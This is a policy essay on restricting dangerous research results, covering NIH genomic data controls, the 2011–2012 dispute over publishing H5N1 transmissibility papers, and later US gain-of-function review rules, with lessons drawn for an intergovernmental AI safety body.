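NIH also tightened the rules for users who still had access. NIH's *Protecting Human Genomic Data When Developing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools and Applications* (2025) forbids them to share generative AI models they have trained on controlled human genomic data, or the models' parameters. A model can sometimes reproduce parts of its training data, so publishing it could expose the genomic records. An AI safety body would face the same problem if a team trained a model on restricted results.

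In December 2025, NIH (2025) proposed making controlled access the default for human genomic data from the research it supports. Researchers could generally share such data openly only if participants had explicitly agreed to this and the institution judged the risk very low. NIH suggested that pooled statistics might not normally need controls. Most human genomic data would have to reach a controlled database within six months of production, the same interval that American funders had allowed before Bermuda. The consultation closed in March 2026. The proposal would reverse the Bermuda rule for the human data it covers, because researchers would have to justify openness rather than restriction.

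While the consultation was under way, scientists returned to Bermuda from 25 to 28 February 2026 for the thirtieth anniversary of the principles. Participants included Robert Waterston and Michael Morgan, who had helped lead the 1996 meeting, and BGI, a Chinese genomics company that had worked on the Human Genome Project. BGI Group (2026) reports that the meeting ended with a first draft of a "Bermuda Principles 2.0 Action Framework". The draft treats genomic data as a global public good and calls for open sharing together with security protection, more help for underdeveloped regions, and better coordination between national genome projects. At least in the company's summary, these aims are much less specific than a promise to release data within a day.

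In July 2026, Britain's Department of Health and Social Care also published *Safeguarding UK human genomic data*, guidance which sets out how institutions should make such data available to approved users.

### What each exception cost and what it saved

The producers' exception did the least harm, since other scientists could still use the data. It mainly caused arguments over who could publish and delayed some papers, but it gave good scientists a reason to run large projects whose data their rivals could use at once. These scientists may have needed the reassurance more than the protection, because participants in the Toronto workshop said that other people's papers had rarely harmed the producers' later publications, though this was an impression and not a count.

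Privacy controls meant more time and paperwork for researchers, but made it possible to share records that could never have been posted openly online. By 2014 more than 2,200 investigators in 41 countries had obtained data from 304 studies through dbGaP and produced over 900 publications, according to CI4CC's *NIH issues finalized policy on genomic data sharing* (2014). These figures exclude people who were refused access or never applied. Controlled access also depends on users following the terms they agreed to, and the US Government Accountability Office has recommended that NIH monitor users more thoroughly.

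The 2008 closure of pooled data is harder to defend in hindsight. The absence of known misuse is weak evidence that the closure was unnecessary, because someone who secretly identified a patient would have no reason to report it. But NIH acted within days and then took ten years to reverse the decision for most studies, by which time similar data had long been available elsewhere. An AI safety body could avoid such a delay by giving every emergency restriction an expiry date, so that officials would have to justify renewing it.

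Indonesia's refusal deprived the WHO network of samples from the country with the most bird flu deaths. It also pushed governments to negotiate a bargain that gave countries a reason to keep sharing, which free release had not done. No one yet knows how well companies would honour their promises to supply vaccine, because there has been no influenza pandemic since 2011. Countries without AI laboratories may want a similar bargain before they contribute to AI safety research.

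The security limits did the most immediate harm to research. The NIH ban covered 21 databases and halted projects with collaborators in the named countries, according to *Researchers from China and five other ‘countries of concern’ barred* (2025), a news report reposted by the University of Marburg. Fierce Biotech's *NIH blocks researchers in China, Russia and other countries from multiple databases* notes that one of the databases held cancer statistics that many Chinese scientists used. The limits may have kept sensitive data from hostile governments, but outsiders cannot easily measure how much misuse they prevented. An intergovernmental AI safety body that kept its results in one member's national database would face a similar risk, since that government could shut out other members without asking them. Keeping copies in several countries would reduce this risk, but would also create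 more places from which the results could be stolen.

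## Why were two bird flu papers held back in 2011, and why were they published?

Genome researchers restricted their data to protect careers, privacy and national interests, but the objection to publishing bird flu research in 2011 was that the results might help someone start a pandemic. That December the US government, on the advice of the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), asked two journals to leave the methods and other details out of papers on the H5N1 virus. The government then tried to arrange for only vetted scientists and health officials to receive the missing details, but failed. By June 2012 both journals had published revised versions with nothing left out.

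### Two papers and a first review

H5N1 mainly infects birds, and most people known to have caught it had been exposed to infected ones. WHO had recorded 576 human cases since 2003, of whom 339 died, according to the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' *Biological Security* (2012), the record of a hearing that April. That is a death rate of 59%, not counting any undiagnosed mild infections. A strain that spread easily between people and stayed as lethal would be a catastrophe, but before 2011 scientists did not know whether H5N1 could adapt to spread between mammals.

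Two groups with NIH funding produced altered H5N1 bird flu viruses that spread between ferrets through the air. Ron Fouchier led one at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the other at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. Influenza researchers often use ferrets because the disease in ferrets resembles human flu in some respects, but they are an imperfect guide to what would happen in people. Fouchier announced his result at a conference in Malta in September 2011 and submitted his paper to *Science*. Kawaoka submitted his to *Nature*.

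Officials had already checked Fouchier's project several times. The Dutch health minister listed the checks in a February 2012 letter to the lower house of parliament, part of the Tweede Kamer's *Vogelpestcrisis (Aviaire influenza)* (2012) series. NIH had assessed the proposal with outside experts, American inspectors had visited the laboratory, and a Dutch ministry had licensed the genetic modification. But the ministry considered only safety, and the question of whether to publish the results came up once the manuscripts were finished.

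Scientific American's *Biosecurity Panel Flailed in Oversight of Mutant Bird Flu* reports that couriers began delivering the manuscripts to eight NSABB members on 12 October 2011, with instructions to destroy them after review. In November the full board unanimously opposed publishing either paper in full. The board's acting chair, Keim (2012), told the Senate in *Testimony of Dr. Paul S. Keim* that members then disagreed about what to recommend instead and settled on publication with key elements removed.

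On 20 December, NIH announced the board's advice that the journals publish the general conclusions but omit details that would let someone repeat the experiments to do harm. The board also recommended that the authors explain the possible health benefits and the safety measures they had taken (statement reproduced in Institute of Medicine and National Research Council, *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza*, 2013). The advice was not binding, since neither the board nor the US government could stop publication. *Science* and *Nature* agreed in principle, provided the government found a way to give the full papers to researchers and health officials who needed them.

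The board explained its reasons in *Science* on 31 January 2012. It judged the potential harm to be "of unusually high magnitude" and called its recommendation unprecedented in the life sciences. But it wanted the world to know that H5N1 could adapt to mammals, so that governments could prepare. In Bostrom's terms, the board sought to reduce the data hazard by withholding the specifics, and accepted the risk of releasing the idea.

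### The pause and the Geneva meeting

On 20 January 2012, Fouchier, Kawaoka and other influenza researchers announced a voluntary 60-day pause on experiments that made highly pathogenic bird flu viruses more transmissible in mammals, and on any further work with the H5N1 viruses that already spread between ferrets. The journals separately agreed to delay publishing the papers.

WHO then invited 22 people to Geneva on 16 and 17 February. Under tight security, they read the full and shortened versions of both papers and questioned the researchers. They concluded that full publication was preferable from a public health perspective, but first they wanted a campaign to explain the research to the public and a review of its safety and security implications. They also asked the researchers to extend the pause, which lasted until January 2013, according to van der Bruggen (2015), in *Gain-of-Function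 Debate*.

The Geneva meeting was unanimous on most points, but its membership and remit were narrow. Butler reported in *Nature*, in *Research on Highly Contagious Avian Flu Now Likely to Be Published*, that the participants were mainly flu researchers. WHO had asked them to find practical solutions and leave the wider social questions for later. On 7 March, Dutch ministers complained to the lower house of parliament that no experts on security or weapons proliferation had attended. Keim and the US government's representatives still opposed full publication when the meeting ended.

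### Why limited distribution failed

When NIH announced the board's advice in December, it said the government was working on secure access for people with a legitimate need. By late March the government had told the board that such access was impossible.

Some of the obstacles were practical. The report of the Geneva meeting listed questions about who would qualify for access, which organisation would decide, how it would send the information securely, and whether the recipients could keep it confidential. The people who might use the results worked in public health agencies, animal health services and laboratories in many countries, and each additional recipient would have made a leak more likely. Knowledgeable scientists could also have worked out much of what was missing, because neither team had used new methods. Richard Ebright, a biodefence expert who thought NIH should never have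 funded the research, told *Nature* that many flu researchers had already seen the papers.

Export law created a further problem. It covers technical information as well as goods, and normally exempts basic research, but in the United States the exemption holds only while researchers share their results openly. The two teams lost it when they agreed to limit who could see the details. WRVO's *Bird Flu Studies Mired In Export Control Law Limbo* (2012), a report from National Public Radio, explains that the papers then came under export controls, which made it hard to share the details even with the people who were meant to see them. Before the board's second review, officials had to obtain American and Dutch export licences so that foreign experts at the meeting could read the revised papers. The experts received paper copies and had to hand them back.

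Freedom-of-information law may have been another obstacle. Anyone can request a US agency's unclassified records, and the agency needs a legal ground to refuse, so a government office holding the full papers might have had to release them. The evidence for this is weaker than for export law. The NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), the report of its second review, mentions "complex questions", many of them legal, without naming the laws. Michael Imperiale, a microbiologist on the board, told National Public Radio only that members had heard of "various legal and security impediments".

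Classification would have given the government a legal basis for restricting the papers, but it would also have excluded most of the foreign health officials who were supposed to benefit. Ebright doubted that classifying the papers after the fact could work, since information that had already circulated unclassified could not be made secret again.

Imperiale said the board had recommended limited publication because it understood that there would be a way to share the rest. Without one, members had to choose between publishing everything and publishing nothing. Both the majority and the dissenters still asked the government to create a controlled way to share such details in future cases. The Geneva participants also saw a possible need for one, but did not think anyone could set it up quickly enough for these papers. An intergovernmental AI safety body that wants to share some results only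 with vetted recipients would have to decide who those recipients are, and which country's law applies when they receive the results, before it has anything urgent to share.

### How early statements exaggerated the danger

While the board deliberated, the public believed that Fouchier's virus was highly contagious and deadly. After the Malta conference, *New Scientist* reported that the virus had spread to ferrets in separate cages and killed them. In November Fouchier told *Science*'s news site that it was "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make". His medical centre stated on its website that bird flu "spreads more easily among humans than previously thought", although nobody had tested the altered virus in humans. Keim said anthrax was not scary at all by comparison. In January ABC News reported that all 40 ferrets in the experiment had died.

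Sandman's *Science versus Spin* (2012) collects most of these statements and compares them with what Fouchier said later. At an American Society for Microbiology panel on 29 February 2012, Fouchier said that the virus appeared to spread poorly and that none of the ferrets that caught it through the air had died or become severely ill. Sandman, a risk-communication consultant, suspects that Fouchier played up the danger when he wanted attention and played it down when alarm threatened his paper, though Sandman acknowledges that he is inferring these motives.

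Fouchier blamed misquotation in the press and a misunderstanding on the board. He told reporters that his original manuscript had included the facts about lethality, but less explicitly than it could have (Yong (2012), in *Why did a US advisory board reverse its stance on publishing mutant flu papers?*). Imperiale, who had read that manuscript, said it had led the board to believe that infection through the air was lethal. Outsiders cannot settle the matter because the original version remains confidential.

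Secrecy also helped the mistake persist. Fouchier said he had not felt free to correct it while the journal and then the board were reviewing his work. On 19 April, seven weeks after the correction, Dutch ministers still told the Tweede Kamer that the altered virus had kept its ability to cause disease. A week later, Senator Joseph Lieberman opened the Senate hearing by describing a strain that "could easily infect humans".

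The correction made the papers look less alarming but did not resolve the board's main worry. Seven members commented to *Science*'s news site in early March, and nearly all said they were still concerned. A dangerous virus had gained the ability to spread between mammals, and flu viruses can become more or less lethal as they adapt to a new host. Survival in ferrets also does not prove that people would survive.

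### The second review

The board met again in closed session on 29 and 30 March 2012. It unanimously recommended publishing Kawaoka's revised paper in full. It voted 12 to 6 to recommend publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper, after he had made some scientific clarifications.

The board supported unrestricted publication unless someone could directly misuse the information to create a significant and near-term danger to public health, or the information was so dangerous that no benefit could justify the risk. The majority found that neither exception applied to either paper, because the viruses described did not appear to be both highly lethal and able to spread through the air. The majority also said that Fouchier should not include anything that would let a reader make a virus with both properties.

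The six dissenters read the same manuscript and reached the opposite conclusion. They thought Fouchier's viruses appeared to be as harmful as the natural strain they came from, and that his paper would immediately help someone who wanted to misuse it. Kawaoka's paper worried them less because he had worked with less virulent strains. Much of the disagreement was therefore about what the experiment had shown rather than how to balance scientific freedom against security.

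Since November, the authors had rewritten their papers to make the results clearer and explain their use. Keim suspected that the board would have voted against the original versions even with all the other new information. The US government had also issued a policy on 29 March for reviewing dangerous research earlier. Keim said the policy influenced his view because he worried most about the next experiment.

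The board also received evidence that the public could not check. Some of it concerned the spread and natural evolution of H5N1, and the majority thought it strengthened the argument that the results would help surveillance. Fouchier said part of this evidence would appear in his paper and part in another. US intelligence officials also gave the board a classified briefing. Keim told the Senate that the briefing gave many board members the impression that full publication would not appreciably increase the risk of misuse, and that withholding the papers would probably have undesirable political consequences.

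No one can say how many votes each of these changes moved. Losing the compromise probably mattered a great deal, because members who still preferred limited publication could no longer choose it. The second vote is therefore poor evidence that the first recommendation was mistaken. Keim thought the 12 to 6 split showed that the board still saw great potential for misuse in this kind of research.

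### The complaint about the March meeting

Michael Osterholm, one of the six, directs an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota. He complained to NIH in a six-page letter that soon leaked. CIDRAP News, which Osterholm's centre publishes, summarised the letter in *NSABB member says officials stacked deck for board's H5N1 decision* (2012) and disclosed the connection.

Osterholm argued that NIH had chosen an agenda and speakers that would lead the board to reverse itself, though he said he was not suggesting a sinister motive. The experts who assessed how easily others could repeat the work did similar research, so the decision would affect them. The board had not heard from anyone who did frontline surveillance of H5N1. Osterholm called the classified briefing one of the most incomplete he had ever heard, because it ignored careless or rogue scientists who might repeat the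 experiments without proper precautions. Fouchier had also told the meeting about a result that was not in his paper, and Osterholm expected the board to face the same argument over the next manuscript.

Amy Patterson, the NIH official responsible, rejected the charges in a letter described in CIDRAP News' *NIH rejects charge it slanted the H5N1 agenda for NSABB* (2012). She wrote that members had received the draft agenda on 21 March and that her office could find no comment on it from Osterholm. A US agriculture official and a senior WHO official had represented surveillance work, and many members had told her the briefing was thorough. She also pointed out that the board's members were experts chosen for their impartiality.

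Patterson's reply weakens the charge that NIH excluded critics, since Osterholm had a chance to object to the agenda and presented some of the missing arguments himself. It answers Osterholm's point about conflicts of interest less well. Few people understand this kind of experiment except those who work on it, so a board needs these researchers' knowledge, but it also needs technical advisers whose own research does not depend on the outcome. Developers of advanced AI similarly have both expertise and a stake in the outcome when they advise on what others may safely publish about their models.

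### Surveillance and vaccines against misuse and accident

Supporters of publication expected the results to improve surveillance. If health officials knew which genetic changes helped H5N1 spread between mammals, they could look for those changes in samples from birds, pigs and people, and act early if they found any. The results might also help governments choose strains for vaccines and decide how much vaccine to stockpile.

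This argument depends on officials collecting samples quickly and having the means to respond, which the dissenters doubted. They noted that existing surveillance was poorly equipped to detect a highly transmissible virus before it had spread. They also noted that H5N1 might adapt differently in nature than in the laboratory, so officials who concentrated on the published changes might overlook more important ones. Osterholm said that experts at the UN Food and Agriculture Organization and elsewhere had told him the data would not fundamentally change practice in affected countries without major new resources. Even the majority described the health benefits as potential and called for more research to confirm them.

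Opponents of publication feared that a government, a terrorist group or a single scientist might use the papers to make a pandemic virus. The majority and the intelligence briefing gave little support to the idea that publication would soon make this much more likely, but the intelligence officials' reasoning is not public. Even a small probability could matter, because a pandemic might kill millions.

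In December the board also feared that publication would encourage more laboratories to work with such viruses, making an accidental release more likely. Removing the methods would have reduced this risk only partly, because other teams were familiar with the methods and would still have known that the experiment was possible and worth publishing in a leading journal. Safety rules and funding decisions could address accidents more directly than editing a paper could.

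Withholding the papers also created a diplomatic problem. The researchers had used virus material from Vietnam and Indonesia, and Indonesia had earlier stopped sharing samples because it thought others were taking the benefits. WHO warned on 30 December 2011 that the research must not undermine the sample-sharing agreement its members had reached that May. The majority of the NSABB feared that the United States would appear to be withholding useful health information from the countries most at risk, and that those countries would cooperate less in future. This was the strongest argument against the United States restricting the papers, because surveillance of H5N1 depended on samples from those countries whether or not anyone published the results.

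### The Dutch export licence

NIH director Francis Collins accepted the board's new advice on 19 April. In *Statement by NIH Director Francis Collins, M.D., Ph.D. on the NSABB Review*, Collins (2012) said that the health secretary agreed with him, but that the Dutch government was still conducting its own review. Kawaoka's paper could go ahead, and *Nature* published it in the first week of May.

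Fouchier could not yet send his revised manuscript to *Science*. European rules against the spread of weapons require a licence to export certain viruses or detailed information on how to make them, and Dutch officials decided that the manuscript contained such information. They had no other legal means of controlling it, according to van der Bruggen, a Dutch political scientist who worked on the country's biosecurity policy. They also had to act before Fouchier submitted it because, he said, *Science* would then have a constitutional right to publish it in the United States.

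Fouchier argued that his work was basic scientific research, which the rules exempt. He told reporters that his team would never apply for an export permit for a scientific paper, because that would set a precedent (CIDRAP News' *Fouchier plans to flout Dutch export law, publish H5N1 study*). He risked up to six years in prison and a fine, and eventually applied under protest.

The Dutch government held its own meeting in The Hague on 23 April. It told the Tweede Kamer that thirty experts attended, this time including specialists in security and weapons proliferation as well as health and science. Four days after the meeting, the state secretary responsible told parliament in *Vogelpestcrisis (Aviaire influenza)* (Bleker, 2012) that he had decided to grant the licence. He had taken into account the NSABB's advice and the American government's decision to accept it. *Science* published Fouchier's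 paper on 22 June 2012.

Erasmus Medical Center went to court to establish that the government had no right to demand a licence for a scientific paper. On 20 September 2013 a Dutch district court ruled for the government, relying partly on a UN Security Council resolution against the spread of weapons of mass destruction. An appeal court in Amsterdam annulled that judgment in mid-2015 on procedural grounds, holding that the medical centre had no case to bring because it had applied for and received the licence.

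The appeal court therefore never decided whether the research was basic or whether the government could require a licence for it. In an interview in Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015), van der Bruggen said that scientists and their lawyers generally assumed a licence was still needed. Anyone challenging the rule would have to sue before applying for a licence or after being refused one, and the case could take years. The government later told the Tweede Kamer that, before publishing, researchers must check whether they need a licence.

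Export control also suited scientific communication poorly. Van der Bruggen noted that a paper in a Dutch journal might formally need no licence, even though readers abroad could see it within minutes. Fouchier had described his first results in Malta before anyone asked him for a permit. AI researchers could face the same problem if governments apply export rules to results that an international team has already discussed by email or at a conference.

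### After publication

Nobody has publicly linked an outbreak or an attack to either paper. This is mildly reassuring, but it does not show that the board overestimated the danger in its first review, because the board was worried about a rare event with enormous consequences. A laboratory or government that misused the results in secret would also have no reason to reveal it.

The benefits are almost as hard to establish. Health agencies examine H5N1 samples for signs that the virus is adapting to mammals, but they draw on many studies, including observations of natural outbreaks. To show that publishing these two papers in full helped, someone would need evidence that officials detected a threat earlier or chose a better vaccine because of details the shortened versions would have left out. Officials would have learned from the shortened versions that H5N1 could adapt to mammals.

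The drawbacks of the delay are easier to estimate. The papers came out about six months after the board's first advice became public. In early April 2012, just after the board's second vote, Fouchier said the delay had been necessary to examine the issue and explain it to the public, although he had opposed the restrictions.

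## Did the review rules written after the bird flu dispute work?

From 2012 the US government tried to identify dangerous pathogen research before anyone had written a paper about it. It has replaced its rules several times since, and the best-documented version led to special reviews of only four projects. Reviewers changed two of them and rejected the riskiest part of the other two, so the process did affect the research that reached it. Its main weakness was that officials referred so few projects.

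### The 2012 policy

The government issued its first policy on 29 March 2012. The text, which the Institute of Medicine and National Research Council reprinted, set two conditions for review. A project had to involve one of 15 listed pathogens and toxins, such as H5N1 or the Ebola virus. Reviewers also had to expect one of seven effects, such as making the agent more harmful, more transmissible or resistant to treatment.

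The agency that paid for the research decided whether it was dual-use research of concern. It checked proposals before funding them and progress reports afterwards, so it could notice if a project became dangerous. The agency and the researchers then agreed on a plan to reduce the risk. They could alter the experiment, add safety measures or settle in advance how to communicate the results. If no plan reduced the risk enough, the agency could ask the researchers to remove details from their papers, classify the work, or refuse or end its funding. A companion policy of September 2014 required institutions to review such work too, and NIH (2014) told its grantees they had a year to prepare.

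Outsiders cannot tell how often these reviews changed anything, because the agencies reported the outcomes to the White House but not to the public. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reports in *High Risk Research* (2026) that NIH supported roughly 200 to 300 proposals and projects a year involving the listed agents between December 2017 and June 2024. That figure includes projects that met only the first of the two conditions.

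### The 2014 funding pause

In July 2014 a series of accidents with pathogens at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) revived the argument, as Scientific American reported. That October the government stopped funding new projects that could make influenza viruses, or the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS, more harmful or more transmissible. It also asked scientists already doing such work to stop voluntarily, whoever was paying them, while the NSABB and the National Research Council reassessed the risks and benefits (BioWorld's *Regulatory front* (2014)). Arturo Casadevall, a microbiologist and former NSABB member, called the plan "a knee-jerk reaction".

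The pause left officials with difficult cases. In 2016, staff at NIH's infectious disease institute flagged a proposal because the pause might cover it. The proposal came from EcoHealth Alliance, an American non-profit that studied bat coronaviruses with the Wuhan Institute of Virology. The staff then let EcoHealth draft an unusual rule to govern its own work, according to The Intercept's *Lab That Created Risky Avian Flu Had "Unacceptable" Biosafety Protocols*.

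### Four projects under the 2017 framework

In 2017 the government lifted the pause, and the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), NIH's parent department, replaced it with a special review. The review covered research that officials reasonably expected to create, transfer or use an enhanced pandemic pathogen, meaning one that someone had made more transmissible or more virulent in humans. Pathogens found in nature did not count as enhanced, however dangerous, according to the *Enhanced Potential Pandemic Pathogen Oversight Framework* from the Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response, the HHS office that coordinated the reviews.

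A proposal first had to pass ordinary scientific peer review. The funding agency then decided whether to refer it to a group at HHS, which weighed the risks and benefits before the agency released any money. The group's recommendation was not binding, according to The Hill's *HHS policy for monitoring gain-of-function virus research unclear, GAO says*. Researchers who failed the review lost the funding for that work, but the framework did not stop them from doing it with funding from another source.

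ASPR's *Research Reviews* lists every project that the group considered:

| Referred | Subject | Group's finding | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | How H7N9 bird flu comes to spread through the air | Acceptable with changes | Funds released in 2019 |
| 2018 | How bird flu viruses spread between mammals | Acceptable with changes | Funds released in 2019 |
| 2019 | Influenza research and surveillance centres | Enhanced-pathogen work not acceptable as proposed | NIH funded the rest |
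| 2024 | Not public | Enhanced-pathogen work not acceptable as proposed | NIH funded nothing |

For the two projects referred in 2018, the group found no safer method that would have answered the same question equally well. NIH made the group's changes a condition of the grants. Both projects had passed peer review in 2013, so the researchers waited about six years to do the disputed experiments, mostly because of the pause. The HHS review took less than two years, but ASPR gives no exact dates.

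Critics have described the panel as a rubber stamp. Reason (2025), a libertarian magazine, wrote that the panel had looked at a handful of experiments and allowed almost all of them. But ASPR's list shows that the panel turned down the riskiest work in two of four cases. The list also conflicts with an earlier HHS page, which described some of the enhanced-pathogen research referred in 2019 as acceptable. Outsiders cannot check which is right, because HHS does not publish proposals it declined to fund.

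### Projects that never reached the panel

A more serious complaint is that the panel reviewed too few projects. The Washington Post searched NIH's grant database and found eight projects that appeared to need review, when HHS had reviewed three. In 2022, Boston University scientists made a hybrid version of the COVID-19 virus without a special review. NIH's infectious disease institute said they had not sought approval, and other scientists replied that the guidance on when to seek it was unclear.

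The GAO agreed that the trigger was vague because officials could interpret "reasonably anticipated" subjectively and inconsistently. As a result, HHS could not be sure it was reviewing every proposal it should (Becker's Hospital Review, *HHS' oversight of pathogen research is lacking, report finds*). The definition was also narrow, covering pathogens that were both highly transmissible and highly virulent (GAO, *Public Health Preparedness*, 2023). The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (2023) warned that this emphasis could cause officials to overlook research that might lead to a pandemic. It wanted to include pathogens that were at least moderately transmissible, such as the COVID-19 virus (Washington Examiner, *Advisers call for greater NIH oversight of pathogens including coronavirus*).

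A rule aimed at a few extreme experiments should produce few referrals, so the small number does not by itself prove that NIH was hiding projects. The Washington Post's count was also an outside judgement based on grant records. But NIH had chosen and paid for the research that it was supposed to refer, and a referral could delay or end a project that its own reviewers had recommended. The *Risky Research Review Act* (U.S. Senate, 2025), which a Senate committee approved in September 2025, would give the decision to a separate Life Sciences Research Security Board.

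HHS also kept its reviewers' names secret. In 2023 the GAO recommended that HHS publish a general description of who took part, along with their expertise and how they applied the criteria. HHS neither agreed nor disagreed, and by December 2025 it had not acted. CDC officials cautioned that some information about reviews is proprietary or could threaten security. This is a good reason to withhold details of an experiment but a weak one for withholding totals. Officials at ASPR and the CDC told the GAO that they supported publishing totals.

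The review rules did not cover research without federal money. The government enforced them through grant conditions and had no comparable power over a company that paid for its own experiments. The NSABB's 2023 draft found that privately funded research that could cause a pandemic took place largely out of sight, according to *NIH gain-of-function regulations are vague and secretive, advisers say*, a summary by U.S. Right to Know, a campaign group that investigates such research.

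### What two accidents revealed

Approving a safety plan does not guarantee that a laboratory will follow it. In November 2013, Yoshihiro Kawaoka's laboratory in Wisconsin had two accidents with modified H5N1 viruses, a spill and a needle prick, a week apart. The risk of infection was low, and the university said that neither strain was known to spread between mammals. The university reported both accidents to NIH, as the rules required.

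NIH then learned that the university planned to quarantine all exposed workers at home, even after a high-risk exposure. Earlier that year, Kawaoka had told the agency that he had access to a separate apartment for quarantine. The university later blamed a misunderstanding between him and its staff. NIH threatened to suspend or end the grant, and the university changed its plan. This is the only such threat in the 18 years of incident reports that The Intercept obtained.

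The reporting rule therefore exposed a problem that NIH had missed when it approved the research plan. It did much less to inform the public, which learned of one accident 18 months later and of the other only after several years. Both accidents were relevant to the debate over the 2014 pause. NIH (2026) says anyone can request such reports under freedom-of-information law, but people rarely do so for accidents they haven't heard about.

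### From wider review to prohibition

In May 2024 the Biden administration announced a policy that combined the dual-use rules with the framework for enhanced pandemic pathogens. *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024), a *Science* article reposted by the University of Nebraska Medical Center, reported that the policy would have put more studies under review, though fewer than an earlier proposal. Researchers would assess their own projects first. When NIH was considering an award, it would ask the institution's review committee to confirm the assessment. The riskiest projects would also need approval from a committee at HHS, and institutions would have to report any breach of the grant's safety conditions, according to COGR, an association of research institutions.

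Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who had long criticised the government's rules, gave the policy an A minus for its clarity, but regretted that the public would still not get detailed information about risky projects (Zimmer and Mueller 2024, *New York Times*). The policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, but President Trump ordered it replaced the day before. ASPR lists no reviews under the policy.

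Trump's order told agencies to suspend funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", which it defined as work that makes an infectious agent or toxin more harmful or more transmissible (Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*). An institution that broke the rules could lose its grants immediately and be ineligible for federal life-science funding for up to five years (PolicyRisk).

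NIH suspended 40 projects in 2025, about half of them on tuberculosis, according to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese report on the dispute. The Treatment Action Group, which campaigns for tuberculosis research, counted at least 22 affected tuberculosis grants and reported that NIH's deputy director had flagged another 172 awards for possible suspension. Some of the halted experiments had been standard practice for more than 40 years, according to the American Society for Microbiology's *ASM Leads Letter on Federal Biosecurity & Biosafety Policy*. The 2017 framework probably let risky projects through without review, while the suspensions stopped work on a disease that spreads slowly and can be treated.

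The U.S. government issued the replacement, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, on 20 July 2026. It uses almost the same seven effects as the 2012 policy, but applies them to any biological agent instead of a list of 15. Agencies may not fund research that is likely to have one of these effects and could seriously harm society. If a project might fall into this category, a single new review body must advise whether it does. This body is to finish within 90 days where practicable, or 30 days in urgent cases.

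Several provisions respond to earlier criticisms. The review body must name its members and confirm they have no conflicts of interest. Researchers must state in writing whether their work is dangerous, and the body may audit up to a quarter of the negative answers each year. If an experiment unexpectedly appears to meet the definition, the researcher must stop and tell the funder within 24 hours. Institutions that take federal money must also report risky research paid for by others. Institutions that take no federal money are only "strongly encouraged" to adopt similar controls. The 2025 order had called for a strategy on such research within 180 days, but more than a year later the government was still promising a working group to explore the options.

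Scientists disagree about how strict the policy will be. Lipsitch thought it could turn out anywhere "from too permissive to too restrictive", depending on how agencies apply it (Society of Environmental Journalists' *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*). The American Society for Microbiology objected that the policy's broad categories would make it harder to respond to outbreaks (CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*). The government answers, in ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, that one clear standard replaces several complex and subjective ones. But reviewers still have to judge what counts as a serious harm to society, which leaves at least as much room for interpretation as "reasonably anticipated" did.

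No one can yet test these predictions. The review body was due by mid-October 2026, but in early December ASPR had posted no reviews and said only that a federally funded research centre would run the body, with details to follow. One section of the policy gives agencies 120 days to issue guidance and another gives them 180, so the deadline was either mid-November or mid-January. Projects that officials flagged in 2025 stay on hold until NIH sets its own requirements, according to NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). For some researchers, a suspension that began as temporary has therefore lasted well over a year without a decision on their project.

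### Stricter rules than the neighbours

Canadian federal law requires most laboratories that handle human pathogens to hold a licence, whoever pays for the work, so a private company cannot avoid oversight by turning down public money. In the United States, the same company might face no review of its experiment unless it used one of the dangerous agents that federal law controls directly.

A country can extend its rules abroad by attaching them to its grants. Ron Fouchier's laboratory in Rotterdam received its NIH money through an American institution, which gave NIH a say over research in the Netherlands. The 2026 policy goes further by banning federal funding for life-science research in countries that the U.S. government considers a concern, and by requiring agencies to check that foreign institutions elsewhere have adequate oversight.

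This gives foreign laboratories a reason to adopt American standards only if they want American money. A government that pays for its own research can allow an experiment that the United States has banned, and an accident there could start a pandemic that reaches Americans. WHO's 2022 framework offers governments common principles for managing such risks but cannot require them to adopt the same rules. An intergovernmental AI safety body would face a similar problem if one member banned research that another was willing to fund.

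### Review before funding or before publication

Reviewers who saw a proposal had more choices than those who saw a manuscript. HHS could ask flu researchers to change their experiments, and NIH could fund only the safer part of a project. By the time the NSABB read the two bird flu papers, the viruses already existed, so the board could advise only on how much to publish. A funder can also enforce its decision by withholding money, whereas authors can take a paper that one journal rejects to another.

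This is a good argument for reviewing projects early, but four cases cannot show that early review prevented an accident or an attack. The GAO found no incident in the literature that had definitely resulted from this type of research. Seven of the eight experts it interviewed could not name one either, though one of the seven thought a laboratory accident might have caused the COVID-19 pandemic. The eighth was convinced that such research had caused the pandemic. Without agreement on how much harm the research has done, no one can measure how much the reviews reduced that harm.

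Early review also depends on predicting what an experiment will find. NIH assessed Fouchier's proposal before the dual-use policy existed, but this did not prevent the dispute over his paper. Checks during a project can catch some surprises, but they rely on researchers to recognise a dangerous result and report it, even when they could lose their grant as a result. A journal editor may be the first outsider to see a result that nobody predicted or reported. The 2026 policy suggests that editors consider stricter review for such papers but does not require it.

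## When does publishing a danger help defenders more than attackers?

Publishing a weakness usually makes people safer if defenders can fix it quickly and attackers would probably have found it anyway. Software flaws often meet both conditions, so security researchers tend to publish them once the manufacturer has had time to prepare a fix. Defenders often can't quickly fix the weaknesses found in research on dangerous pathogens, and AI research varies in whether it meets the two conditions.

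In 2026 the AI company Anthropic twice had to decide how much to publish about weaknesses in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and payments private. In July it published two new attacks in full. In December Anthropic and its rival OpenAI announced that they had found weaknesses in cryptography that people use every day, but they kept their methods secret.

### What each side gains

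In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) set out what determines whether published research helps people who want to misuse it more than people who want to stop them.

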